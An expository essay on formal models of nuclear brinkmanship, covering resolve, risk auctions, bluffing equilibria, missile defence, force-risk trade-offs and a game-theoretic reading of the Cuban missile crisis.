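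Risk aversion is harder to separate from resolve. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure 50 dollars to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Suppose a government judges outcomes by how much of its national wealth it keeps, which is all of it after a victory, 90 percent after submitting and none after a disaster. If it goes by the average amount it would keep, it will accept a risk of disaster of up to 10 percent, because a 90 percent chance of keeping everything has the same average as keeping 90 percent for certain.

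A second government faces the same three outcomes but values each at the square root of the wealth it keeps, a standard way to represent risk aversion. It values victory at 10, submission at about 9.49 and disaster at 0, so its resolve is (10 − 9.49)/10, or about 5 percent. A government that liked gambles, and valued each outcome at the square of the wealth it keeps, would have a resolve of 19 percent.

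So risk aversion affects resolve through the payoffs, and an analyst who calculated *R* and then reduced it to allow for caution would count the caution twice. Ellsberg made the same point in a footnote in 1960. He used utilities as defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which reflect a person's choices among gambles as well as their ranking of outcomes. However, Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that researchers who build formal models derive resolve from the costs and benefits of war but routinely take each actor's attitude to risk as given. An outside observer will find it hard to tell low stakes from aversion to risk. A government that refuses a 6 percent risk may care little about the dispute, or it may care a great deal and dislike gambling.

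### An auction paid in risk

In Powell's simplest model, a crisis becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Each state bids by choosing how much cumulative risk it will accept before it quits. The state with the higher bid prevails unless disaster happens first. Both states run the risk set by the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the lower bidder quits. If the bids are equal, the situation on the ground decides the outcome.

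Suppose two states have the payoffs used earlier, a gain of 10 for winning and losses of 10 for submitting and 190 for disaster. A bids 4 percent and B bids 3, so B gives way when the risk reaches 3 percent. At the start of the crisis, A's expected payoff is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 190 = 4. B's is 0.97 × (−10) − 0.03 × 190 = −15.4, which is worse than the −10 it would have had by submitting at once. Both payoffs would be the same if A had bid 9 percent, since B would still have quit at 3.

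Powell points out that brinkmanship is a kind of auction. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but in an all-pay auction the losers pay too. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid instead of their own. Brinkmanship combines the all-pay and second-price rules, because winner and loser both run the amount of risk that the loser bid. Economists also call this a war of attrition. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) similarly models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken played over time, in which both sides can act.

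Because of the all-pay rule, a state should not simply bid its resolve. In an ordinary second-price auction, people do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. A higher bid might win the item at too high a price, and a lower one might lose it at a good price, but a losing bid costs nothing. In a crisis, even the losing side can run a serious risk of disaster. B ran a 3 percent risk and suffered the same humiliation it would have suffered by backing down at the start.

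### Why uncertainty is dangerous

Powell reasons that if states A and B both know that A is more resolved, B expects A to outbid it however much risk it accepts. Holding out would only expose B to danger before it submitted anyway, so it submits immediately. This works even if neither state knows the other's exact resolve, as long as they agree about whose is greater.

The argument assumes that the more resolved state will stay in the contest. Suppose A's resolve is 20 percent and B's is 10, but A is convinced that B will hold on until the risk reaches 30 percent. A does best to quit at once, so neither side runs any risk and B loses nothing by planning to hold on. This is also an equilibrium. A clear balance of resolve therefore prevents a crisis only if both sides also expect the same side to yield.

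When the balance of resolve is unclear, each state may think it is probably the more resolved. Each escalates in the hope that the other will soon give up. When neither does, each learns that the other is more resolved than it had thought. Eventually one decides that the chance of outlasting its rival no longer justifies the danger. As in the simple game of Chicken, disaster can come first even if both have reasoned correctly.

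Powell represents a state's uncertainty about its rival's resolve as a probability distribution, and adjusts the distribution to make the rival seem tougher or weaker. The table below applies his equations to four pairs of states. "Typical resolve" is the median, the level that a state is equally likely to be above or below. The last column averages over all the states that could meet, assuming each side is right about the other's distribution.

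| Typical resolve of A | Typical resolve of B | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

With A's typical resolve fixed at 10 percent, the danger is small when B is probably much less resolved, rises as the two become more closely matched, and falls again when B is probably much more resolved. It peaks at nearly 5 percent when B's typical resolve is about 18 percent. In the last row, either state is equally likely to be the more resolved, but the danger is small because neither is likely to care enough to accept much risk. So uncertainty about who is more resolved is most dangerous when both sides could plausibly be very resolved.

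### How high to bid

A state that does not know its rival's resolve is more likely to outlast the rival if it bids higher, but it will have run a greater risk for nothing if the rival holds out longer. The best bid balances these two effects.

Let *H*(*b*) be the probability that the rival bids less than *b*, and let *h*(*b*) be the density of the rival's bids at *b*. For small *ε*, the probability that the rival bids between *b* and *b* + *ε* is about *h*(*b*) × *ε*. Suppose a state raises its own bid from *b* to *b* + *ε*.

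It gains if the rival's bid lies in that small gap and disaster has not already happened. The state then wins instead of submitting, an improvement of *w* + *s*. The expected gain is therefore (1 − *b*) × *h*(*b*) × *ε* × (*w* + *s*).

Raising the bid slightly hurts the state if the rival's bid is higher still, which has probability 1 − *H*(*b*). The state then runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster before it submits anyway, and disaster is worse than submission by *d* − *s*. The expected loss is (1 − *H*(*b*)) × *ε* × (*d* − *s*).

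At the best bid the two are equal. Dividing through gives

(1 − *b*)*h*(*b*)/(1 − *H*(*b*)) = (*d* − *s*)/(*w* + *s*) = (1 − *R*)/*R*.

The last step follows from the formula for resolve, since 1 − *R* = (*d* − *s*)/(*w* + *d*). The resulting equation is the first-order condition. Its left side is the chance that the rival is about to quit divided by the chance that disaster is about to strike. For a state with a resolve of 10 percent, the right side is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The state should stay in the crisis as long as the rival's quitting in the next moment is at least nine times as likely as disaster. A state with a resolve of 50 percent should stay as long as the rival's quitting is at least as likely as disaster.

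In his appendix, Powell writes the same condition in terms of the rival's resolve instead of the rival's bid. He therefore divides the density of resolve by the slope of the rival's bidding function to get the density of bids. His equation becomes the one above when the costs of fighting and the effect of missile defences are set to zero.

An easy case shows what the bids look like. Let each side think that every level of resolve from 0 to 1 is equally likely in the other, and let both follow the same bidding rule *b*(*R*). The chance that the rival is less resolved than *R* is then just *R*, and the condition becomes

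*b*′(*R*)/(1 − *b*(*R*)) = *R*/(1 − *R*)²,

where *b*′(*R*) is the slope of the bidding rule. A state with no resolve bids nothing, and from that starting point the solution is

*b*(*R*) = 1 − e^(−*R*/(1 − *R*))/(1 − *R*).

Powell's own base case uses a different distribution, in which each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. With his parameters, the bidding rule simplifies to

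*b*(*R*) = 1 − (1/2)^*k*, where *k* = (*R*/(1 − *R*))^(3/2).

| Resolve | Bid if all levels of resolve are equally likely | Bid in Powell's base case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 7% | 18% |
| 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 80% | 91% | 99.6% |

A state with a resolve of 10 percent bids about four times as much in Powell's base case as when all levels of resolve are equally likely, even though its own payoffs are the same in both. In the base case, it has an even chance of being more resolved than its rival. When all levels are equally likely, nine out of ten possible rivals are more resolved, so holding on is less likely to succeed. More generally, Powell finds that states bid less against rivals they believe to be tough and more when they have a reputation for toughness themselves.

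Powell reports that a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of about 1.5 percent in his base case. His formula puts the state's bid at 2.5 percent, although his footnote treats the lower figure as the bid. The lower figure is the average risk the state runs, which is less than its bid because half of its possible rivals quit before the risk reaches that level. If an observer saw this state give up at a 2.5 percent risk and assumed it would never accept more, the observer would underestimate its resolve by a factor of four.

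### Bidding above one's resolve

States at the bottom of the table bid more than their resolve. A state's bid equals its resolve at about 72 percent when all levels of resolve are equally likely, and at exactly 50 percent in Powell's base case. A state with higher resolve than that will let the cumulative danger exceed the largest risk it would have accepted at the outset in exchange for certain victory.

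The total risk a state runs can exceed its resolve because the risks it has already survived do not affect its next decision. For example, a state with a resolve of 10 percent may have survived a 5 percent risk. If it could now win for certain by running a further 10 percent risk, that would be as acceptable as it was at the start, since the payoffs have not changed. Its total risk, counted from the start, would then be 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5 percent. The two chess players in Schelling's example reach an even chance of disaster in the same way, by accepting the risk of one die roll at a time.

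A less resolved state rarely gets this far, because it needs good odds that the rival is about to quit, and each moment that the rival holds out suggests it is tougher than expected. A very resolved state can carry on with much worse odds. At a resolve of 80 percent, it stays in as long as the rival's quitting is at least a quarter as likely as disaster.

Planning to go so far can be rational because the state will seldom have to. When all levels of resolve are equally likely, a state with a resolve of 80 percent bids 91 percent, but four-fifths of its possible rivals are less resolved and will quit earlier. The average risk it runs is about 39 percent. That is still a terrible danger, and only a state that found submission almost as bad as disaster, such as a regime fighting for its survival, would run it. But if two such states met, both would be ready to continue until disaster was almost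 certain.

### Faster crises

Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, showed that in this kind of model a crisis is no more likely to end in disaster when danger builds quickly. If the risk grows faster, both states quit sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same. Nalebuff calls this the neutrality of escalation in the paper's subtitle.

A state willing to bid a 4 percent risk of disaster will hold on for about four days if the danger is 1 percent a day, and for about two days if it is 2 percent. States in the model care about how much risk they run, not how long it takes, so changing the daily danger changes how long they hold on but not the total risk they accept. Powell relies on this result when he lets states bid directly in risk and leaves out time.

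Neutrality implies that a hotline or a better radar that halved the daily chance of an accident would make the crisis no safer, because each side would have a reason to hold out twice as long. This result depends on assumptions that real crises may not meet. Both states have to know how fast the danger is growing. Waiting has to be free apart from the risk, but keeping an army mobilised costs money every day. The danger also has to rise smoothly enough for a state to quit at the level it has chosen. If the smallest available step carries a 10 percent risk, a state that would have stopped at 4 percent must either do nothing or take more risk than it wanted.

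In Powell's model, neither side can also change how fast the danger grows during the crisis. He suggests that relaxing this assumption might help settle an old argument about whether a state gains from being able to win at each level of fighting. Such a state would want the danger to grow more slowly, because it would benefit from more time at that level.

### Missile defence

A state can raise its resolve by making disaster less harmful to itself. On 17 December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence, and its supporters argued that it would stop small nuclear states from blackmailing the United States. Powell used his model to examine that claim.

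Let *e* be the effectiveness of the defence, from 0 for a useless system to 1 for a perfect one. If an attack would have cost *d*, the expected cost is now (1 − *e*)*d*, and the state behaves as though its resolve were

(*w* + *s*)/(*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*).

With *w* = 10, *s* = 10 and *d* = 190, a defence that is 50 percent effective raises resolve from 10 to 19 percent, and one that is 90 percent effective raises it to 69 percent. At 95 percent, the level American planners reportedly required against a small attack, the expected loss from being attacked falls to 9.5. This is less than the loss from submitting, so an attack would no longer count as a disaster in the sense that brinkmanship requires. The threshold depends on the payoffs. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, thought the system might reach 80 to 90 percent on the test range within a few years but would do much worse in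 use.

Powell adds two decisions before the bidding to study a whole confrontation. The United States chooses whether to intervene against a small nuclear state, and that state chooses whether to resist. If it resists, both sides suffer losses in the conventional fighting and bid against each other in risk. Powell assumes that the small state is probably more resolved than the United States, with a 90 percent chance that its resolve is at least 10 percent.

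A better defence makes the United States more likely to intervene and willing to run more risk, and it makes the small state more likely to back down. These effects are small unless the defence is very good. But the crisis also becomes more likely to get out of control, because the defence reduces the small state's fairly clear advantage in resolve. The danger starts to fall once the defence is good enough to give the United States a clear advantage instead. Powell finds that the system must be almost flawless before a nuclear attack becomes less likely than with no defence.

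A missile defence could make an attack more likely and still lower the chance of a warhead getting through, since it would stop some of them. Suppose the chance of an attack is one percent without a defence. If a 50 percent effective system raised it to 1.5 percent, the chance of a warhead getting through would fall to 0.75 percent, but if the system raised it to 3 percent, the chance of a warhead getting through would rise to 1.5 percent. In Powell's calculations, the probability of a successful strike on the United States rises at first as the defence improves, and falls only when the defence is very effective.

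In Powell's model, the United States knows exactly how well its defences work and presses harder because doing so raises its expected payoff, even though a nuclear strike on its territory becomes more likely. Other critics had warned instead that leaders might take too many risks because they overestimated their defences. Powell describes his parameter values as only suggestive, so the exact level of effectiveness at which the danger peaks is not a reliable estimate. He also treats that effectiveness as fixed, although a rival losing leverage could build more missiles.

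## Whether the more resolved state prevails

In Powell's auction, a more resolved state bids more risk, but in other models of brinkmanship it does not always prevail. By 1987, several analysts of mutual assured destruction had concluded that the side more tolerant of disaster wins. Powell then built a crisis game in which the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails. A year later, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve. The most resolved state may lose, and greater resolve can lower both a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff.

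### Taking turns

In these earlier games, the states move in turn instead of each choosing a single bid. A potential challenger first decides whether to dispute the status quo. If it does, each state in turn either gives way or escalates, and escalating risks disaster. In the 1988 game, neither state knows the other's resolve.

Each move can change what the rival believes. A defender facing a challenge must judge how likely a timid state would have been to make it. Powell therefore looks for a sequential equilibrium, a plan for each state and a set of beliefs at each turn. Every move must be the best available given the beliefs, and the beliefs must fit the plans. Slantchev's lecture notes *Sequential Equilibrium* explain that checking every move rules out threats that are not credible.

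A smaller game shows how such equilibria can produce Powell's results. State A can accept the status quo, worth 0 to it, or challenge state B. If A challenges, B can give way or resist, and resisting carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If disaster does not happen, A can give way or escalate, and escalating carries a further 10 percent risk. If A escalates and disaster is again avoided, B gives way. Both states value winning at 10 and giving way at −10.

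B would lose 90 in a disaster, so its resolve is 20 percent. A may be timid, in which case it would lose 810 and its resolve is 2.4 percent, or tough, in which case it would lose 40 and its resolve is 40 percent. B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A is timid.

At the last move, a tough A escalates and a timid A backs down, because only a tough A will accept a 10 percent risk to win. So a timid A that challenges is bluffing. Let *β* be the probability that A is timid, given that it has challenged. B's expected payoff from resisting is then 25.2*β* − 25.2, which is higher than its payoff from submitting if *β* is above about 60 percent.

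A tough A always challenges. If a timid A never bluffed, B would submit to every challenge, and bluffing would carry no risk. If a timid A always bluffed, 80 percent of challenges would be bluffs, B would always resist, and each bluff would have an expected loss of 90. In equilibrium, a timid A bluffs 38 percent of the time, which makes *β* about 60 percent and leaves B indifferent between submitting and resisting. B submits to 90 percent of challenges, which leaves a timid A indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet, since 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90.

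The more resolved state can lose to a bluff. B is about eight times as resolved as a timid A, but when a timid A bluffs, B gives way nine times out of ten because it can't tell the bluff from a tough A's challenge.

### How extra resolve can backfire

Suppose A now builds shelters and B knows about them. The shelters cut a timid A's loss in a disaster from 810 to 210 and a tough A's from 40 to 30. This raises the timid A's resolve to 9 percent and the tough A's to 50 percent. At the last move, the timid A still backs down and the tough A still escalates.

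But with the shelters, a failed bluff has an expected loss of 30 instead of 90. If B went on submitting to 90 percent of challenges, a timid A would bluff every time, so B has to resist more often. In the new equilibrium, B submits to only 75 percent. A tough A's chance of prevailing falls from about 98 to 95 percent, and its expected payoff from 9.05 to 8.1. The example also fits Powell's 1987 finding that some states are more likely to escalate if their adversary is more resolved.

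Extra resolve does not always backfire. If B had thought from the start that A was as likely to be tough as timid, B would have submitted to every challenge, because at most half of them could have been bluffs. A reputation for toughness would have helped A, as it helps states in Powell's 2003 model. The 1988 results show that extra resolve can backfire but do not establish how often it does.

### Better information, more danger

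Powell found that reducing misperception, the gap between what a state believes about its rival and the truth, may destabilise a crisis. In the original example, without the shelters, suppose that A is timid but B thinks the chance of this is only 50 percent. A bluffs, B submits, and there is no danger. If better intelligence then raises B's estimate to 80 percent, B resists some challenges, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 0.38 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.4 percent. If B became certain that A was timid, it would resist every challenge, A would never make one, and the danger would return to zero.

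Powell also found that giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. If the status quo becomes worth 5 to a timid A instead of 0, A still bluffs 38 percent of the time, because that rate depends on B's payoffs. But B submits to 95 percent of challenges instead of 90.

Powell also finds that crises are less likely when the conflict of interest is severe than when it is milder. The same pattern appears in the example if B loses twice as much by submitting. B is then willing to resist even when only 40 percent of challenges are bluffs, so a timid A bluffs less often, and the overall chance of a challenge falls from 50 to 33 percent.

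### Two kinds of defender

Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study a class of crisis games they call contests of nerves and find that, in every equilibrium of every such game, a more resolved defender runs at least as much risk as a less resolved one and does at least as well. "More resolved" here means only that full-scale war would be less bad for the defender.

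In their example, a challenger can try to take something worth 1 from a defender. The challenger thinks the defender is equally likely to be more or less resolved. If challenged, the defender chooses between a safer and a riskier move.

| | Safer move | Riskier move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 5% | 20% |
| Share kept if there is no disaster | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Payoff to less resolved defender (disaster = −2) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
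| Payoff to more resolved defender (disaster = −1) | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The first payoff, for instance, is 0.95 × 0.40 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.28. The less resolved defender does best with the safer move, and the more resolved defender with the riskier one. Switching to the riskier move adds 0.22 to what the defender can expect to keep but raises the risk of disaster by 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only for a defender who would lose less than about 1.47 (0.22 / 0.15) in a disaster.

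The more resolved defender ends up with a payoff of 0.40 and the less resolved one with 0.28, but either would have received 1 if unchallenged. The challenger expects 0.52 against a less resolved defender and 0 against a more resolved one. It goes ahead because it can't tell which it faces, so the defender's greater resolve improves its result in the crisis but doesn't prevent the crisis.

The general proof does not depend on who moves when, or on whether the players bluff. It uses the fact that each kind of defender could copy what the other does. Let *θ*₁ be the payoff from war for the less resolved defender and *θ*₂ the higher payoff for the more resolved one. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances of war that result from their strategies, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the expected value of everything else. In equilibrium neither gains by copying the other, so

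*v*₁ + *q*₁*θ*₁ ≥ *v*₂ + *q*₂*θ*₁

and

*v*₂ + *q*₂*θ*₂ ≥ *v*₁ + *q*₁*θ*₂.

Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives (*q*₂ − *q*₁)(*θ*₂ − *θ*₁) ≥ 0. Since *θ*₂ is greater than *θ*₁, *q*₂ must be at least as large as *q*₁, so the more resolved defender runs at least as much risk. It also does at least as well, because by copying the other defender it would get *v*₁ + *q*₁*θ*₂, which is no less than the *v*₁ + *q*₁*θ*₁ that the other defender gets.

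### What each result compares

The findings are compatible, and both hold in the game with the shelters. A tough A expects a payoff of 9.05 before the shelters and 8.1 after them, while a timid A expects 0 either way. In each case the tough A does better and runs more risk when it challenges, as Kenkel and Schram's theorem requires. Their theorem compares two possible kinds of the same state, facing a rival that cannot tell them apart and so treats them alike.

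Powell's result about lower payoffs compares A's payoff before and after a visible increase in its resolve, to which B responds. His result about the most resolved state losing compares A with B. Kenkel and Schram's theorem, however, does not rank two opponents. They note that their pattern appears in every model in Powell's 1990 book on nuclear deterrence that includes a random risk of escalation.

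The claim that the side more tolerant of disaster wins is true only in a limited sense. A state gains from being more tolerant than its rival supposes, if the rival's beliefs and behaviour stay the same. But it may still lose to a less tolerant rival that bluffs successfully or has a tougher reputation. If the state's tolerance becomes public, the rival may yield sooner or resist more. The claim is safest when it is clear which side is more resolved, but crises usually don't arise in those cases.

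How well a resolved government does also depends on why it is resolved. One that would fall from power if it gave way may run great risks and still end up worse off than a government with little at stake. Kenkel and Schram check a version of the model in which defenders differ in how much they value the prize. More resolved defenders still run at least as much risk of accidental war as less resolved ones, provided that nobody starts a war deliberately. If some do, the total chance of war, accidental or deliberate, can rise with resolve and then fall.

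### When limited action has its own price

In a contest of nerves, every kind of defender bears the same burden for raising the risk. Real governments often create risk through useful actions that require resources, such as running a blockade or arming a rebel group, and the burden is lighter for some governments than for others. Kenkel and Schram call this more general case a contest of capabilities. They argue that Western governments armed Ukraine because they thought the political benefits were worth the danger, not because they were waiting for Russia to lose its nerve.

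Their second example keeps the same two levels of risk and the same shares, but disaster now lowers the less resolved defender's payoff by 0.3 and the more resolved one's by 0.1. Each defender's limited action also directly lowers its own payoff.

| | Safer action | Riskier action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost to less resolved defender | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Direct cost to more resolved defender | 0.10 | 0.40 |
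| Payoff to less resolved defender | −0.085 | 0.04 |
| Payoff to more resolved defender | 0.275 | 0.18 |

Now the less resolved defender takes the 20 percent risk and the more resolved one takes only the 5 percent risk. The more resolved defender loses little by acting at the lower level, but would lose another 0.30 by going further. The less resolved defender loses a lot by acting at all, and going further adds only 0.05 to that loss, so it chooses the action that achieves more.

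The order reverses when the difference in these extra costs exceeds the more resolved defender's advantage in bearing risk. Here the difference is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The advantage is the added risk multiplied by the difference in the defenders' losses from disaster, or 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. If the more resolved defender's extra cost were below 0.08 instead of 0.30, the usual order would return. In a contest of nerves, both defenders have the same extra cost, so the order cannot reverse.

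The more resolved defender still has the higher payoff in this example, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A state can be willing to run nuclear risks but weak at everything short of nuclear war, and Kenkel and Schram suggest North Korea as a possible case. In other countries, resolve and capability may go together, because good communications and reliable bombers help in both nuclear and conventional war. An observer therefore can't infer from a government's caution that it fears disaster more than a bolder government does, without knowing how burdensome its other options are.

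### The trade-off between power and risk

Sending more troops may help a state win a limited war but also make the war more likely to escalate. Powell added this trade-off to brinkmanship theory in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*. As Peter Schram explains in *Appendix for “Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance”* (2025), the challenger first chooses how much force to use, and the defender then decides how much nuclear risk the fighting will carry.

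Powell's main result is that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. A resolved defender is more willing to make a large attack very risky, so the challenger has a reason to keep the attack small. Resolve can therefore protect a state by limiting the force its rival uses, even if it does not prevent a conflict.

A simplified calculation shows how a sharper trade-off between force and safety can make disaster less likely. Suppose a challenger gains 10 by winning, loses 200 in a disaster, and chooses enough force to win with probability *p*. The risk of disaster is *k* × *p*², where *k* measures how readily the fighting escalates. The challenger's expected payoff is roughly 10*p* − 200*kp*², which is greatest when *p* = 1/(40*k*). If *k* is 4 percent, the challenger uses enough force for a 62.5 percent chance of winning and runs a 1.6 percent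 risk of disaster. If *k* doubles to 8 percent, the challenger halves *p*, and the risk falls to 0.8 percent. The risk falls because it depends on the square of *p*, so halving *p* more than offsets the doubling of *k*.

This helps explain the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. Stability at the nuclear level can encourage fighting below it, because states that are confident a limited war will not turn nuclear have less reason to avoid one. In Powell's version, a less stable nuclear balance, meaning one with a sharper trade-off between power and risk, makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at lower levels. Part of the reason is that the challenger moves from a large attack to a smaller one, as it does in the calculation.

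Some strategists look for ways around the trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional success if, among other conditions, its forces can succeed without crossing the escalation threshold it wants to avoid. That requires more control over events than brinkmanship assumes. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats brinkmanship and the stability-instability paradox as models for different crises, depending on how far leaders can control escalation and how much they would gain by using nuclear weapons first.

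### More force, less time

Powell assumes that adding conventional forces always makes escalation more likely. Schram drops this assumption in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* because a one-sided war tends to end quickly and a short war leaves less time for accidents. In his model, a defender chooses its forces, a challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then gives way or fights.

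Let *p* now be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. The war ends conventionally at a rate of *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is lowest when the two sides are evenly matched, and turns nuclear at a rate of *n*. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore

*n*/(*n* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

With the values Schram uses for one of his graphs (*α* = 0.1 and *n* = 0.04), this chance is about 9 percent if the sides are evenly matched. It falls to 3.5 percent if the defender's chance of winning is either 90 percent or 10 percent. A defender that wants to avoid a long and dangerous war may prefer either a very strong force or a very weak one.

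To deter a challenge, the defender has to be willing to fight, and fighting has to look unprofitable to the challenger. Let *v* be the value of the disputed territory, *c* the cost of conventional fighting per unit of time and *N* the cost of a nuclear exchange, with subscripts for the defender and challenger. The defender is willing to fight if

*αv*_D/(1 − *p*) ≥ *c*_D + *nN*_D,

and the challenger stays away from a willing defender if

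*αv*_C/*p* ≤ *c*_C + *nN*_C.

In each condition, the left side is the value of a conventional victory multiplied by the rate at which it occurs, and the right side is the cost of fighting plus the expected cost of a nuclear exchange. The table applies these conditions to a defender that values the territory at 18 and a challenger that values it at 10, with the costs Schram uses for the same graph. It measures force by the defender's chance of winning.

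| Rate of nuclear escalation (*n*) | Force needed for the defender to be willing to fight | Force needed to make war unprofitable for the challenger | Force needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 0.08 | 65% | 16% | 65% |

A moderate nuclear danger lets the defender rely on fewer troops because it frightens the challenger. A greater danger also frightens the defender, who then needs better odds of a conventional victory to be willing to fight. Schram concludes that nuclear risk and conventional forces are imperfect substitutes. He expects nuclear risk to reduce the forces needed when both sides value the territory highly, as they did West Berlin, and to increase them when both value it less. So a state cannot always strengthen its position by making a crisis more dangerous, because the danger may make the state itself less willing to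 fight.

Schram uses the advantage of short wars to explain some forceful behaviour that Powell's model does not. In November 1956, 30,000 Soviet troops invaded Hungary and defeated its revolution in eight days. When Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev answered that perhaps "they simply did not have time to do so." In 2019 India sent at least 40,000 more soldiers and police to Kashmir when it ended the region's autonomy, which left Pakistan with few ways to respond. Both cases fit Schram's theory, but governments have many reasons to end a revolt or prevent unrest quickly. Schram acknowledges this for Hungary, and has no record of the Indian government's deliberations. By contrast, the restraint India and Pakistan showed in the 1999 Kargil War fits Powell's model.

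The two models also differ on how a defender can prove its resolve. In Powell's 2015 model, raising the nuclear risk harms the defender only if war breaks out, so a timid defender can make the same threat as a resolved one. A resolved defender can set itself apart only by sometimes fighting. In Schram's model, it can show its resolve without a war by building a larger army than it needs, spending more than a timid defender would. The challenger sees the army and stays away. Schram adds in an appendix that troops are visible, whereas a government could claim to have made its nuclear forces more accident-prone without having done so.

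A state can show resolve peacefully in this way only if it has the time and money to build the army before the challenger acts. Schram's model also leaves out crises in which nuclear danger arises without conventional fighting, and he names the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

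## What nuclear crises show

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual test of whether shared risk decides disputes between nuclear powers. American and Soviet forces barely fired on each other, so fear of what might happen next must largely explain the outcome. The crisis is also unusually well documented, because Kennedy secretly recorded his advisers' meetings and historians gained access to Soviet records after the Cold War.

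### Thirteen days over Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Dixit and colleagues put the first deployment at about 40 missiles, at a time when American reconnaissance had found only four in the Soviet Union that could reach the United States. Khrushchev thought Kennedy would accept the missiles once they were in place, as the Soviet Union had accepted American missiles in Turkey. He planned to follow this with an ultimatum over Berlin.

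An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. He and a group of advisers known as ExComm secretly debated a response for six days. At first they discussed only air strikes and an invasion. Opinion shifted towards a naval blockade when the civilians learned that the military chiefs wanted a massive air attack and would rather do nothing than strike the missile sites alone. On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles already in Cuba.

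The American blockade of Cuba could stop further shipments, but it could not remove the Soviet missiles already there. It also brought American and Soviet ships close together, where a frightened captain might start a fight. Dixit and colleagues interpret the blockade as a threat that leaves something to chance, because Kennedy had created a danger that Khrushchev could end by withdrawing the missiles.

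Soviet leaders decided even before Kennedy's speech that they would not let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October they were willing to give up the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, although they also agreed to look for better terms. Khrushchev offered this deal in a private letter on Friday 26 October. Then he noticed that the American navy was letting civilian ships through, and that a well-connected columnist had suggested exchanging the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. On Saturday he publicly demanded that exchange. American officials had wanted a gentle blockade to reduce the danger, but Khrushchev took their restraint as a reason to hold out for more.

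That day Kennedy sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador with terms. The United States would promise not to invade Cuba, and would remove its missiles from Turkey a few months later if Moscow kept that part secret. Kennedy wanted an answer within a day. On Sunday morning Soviet radio announced that Moscow would withdraw its missiles from Cuba.

### Dangers that neither leader chose

Saturday, October 27th 1962, was the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis. A Soviet officer in Cuba interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and shot down an American spy plane. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect it. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, ordered his gunners to fire on every American aircraft over the island and refused a Soviet request to rescind the order. At another point in the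 crisis, Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points towards the Soviet Union without telling President Kennedy.

Also on 27 October, the crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, three officers had to agree to fire, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Dixit and colleagues add a newer account by the historian Serhii Plokhy, in which the submarine had surfaced and its captain mistook flares from American aircraft for an attack. He ordered a dive and told the crew to ready the torpedo. A signalman with a searchlight got stuck ahead of Arkhipov on the way below, so Arkhipov was still outside when an American destroyer signalled an apology. He passed this on, and the captain cancelled the order.

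This was autonomous risk, but it gave the Soviet Union no leverage because the Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon. Estimates of the danger depended heavily on what people knew. Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred because he thought American nuclear superiority would force Khrushchev to back down. Kennedy put it at 20 percent on the day the blockade began, and some accounts say he later put it between one in three and even.

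### The crisis as a thirteen-round game

Dixit and colleagues model these events as a game of Chicken with one round for each day from 16 to 28 October. In each round, each side either concedes or defies. A side gains 1 by winning, loses 1 by conceding alone and loses *C* in a disaster. Each side knows its own *C* but thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

If both sides defy on a given day, disaster may strike that day. The chance of disaster starts at 1 percent, reaches Kennedy's 20 percent around the middle of the crisis and climbs steeply on the last Friday and Saturday. On Sunday it is 100 percent, because American plans for an invasion would have gone into effect. Neither side can change these risks except by conceding.

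The solution works backwards from the last day. Each day has a threshold, and a side concedes if its *C* is above it. Suppose that every side still playing on the last day has a *C* below 1.44. The threshold is then 1.2, so there is a one-in-six chance that the other side concedes. A side whose *C* is exactly 1.2 has an expected payoff of −5/6 whether it concedes or defies. If it concedes, it loses 1 unless the other side concedes too. If it defies, its expected payoff is 1/6 − 5/6 × 1.2. A side that fears disaster less does better by defying.

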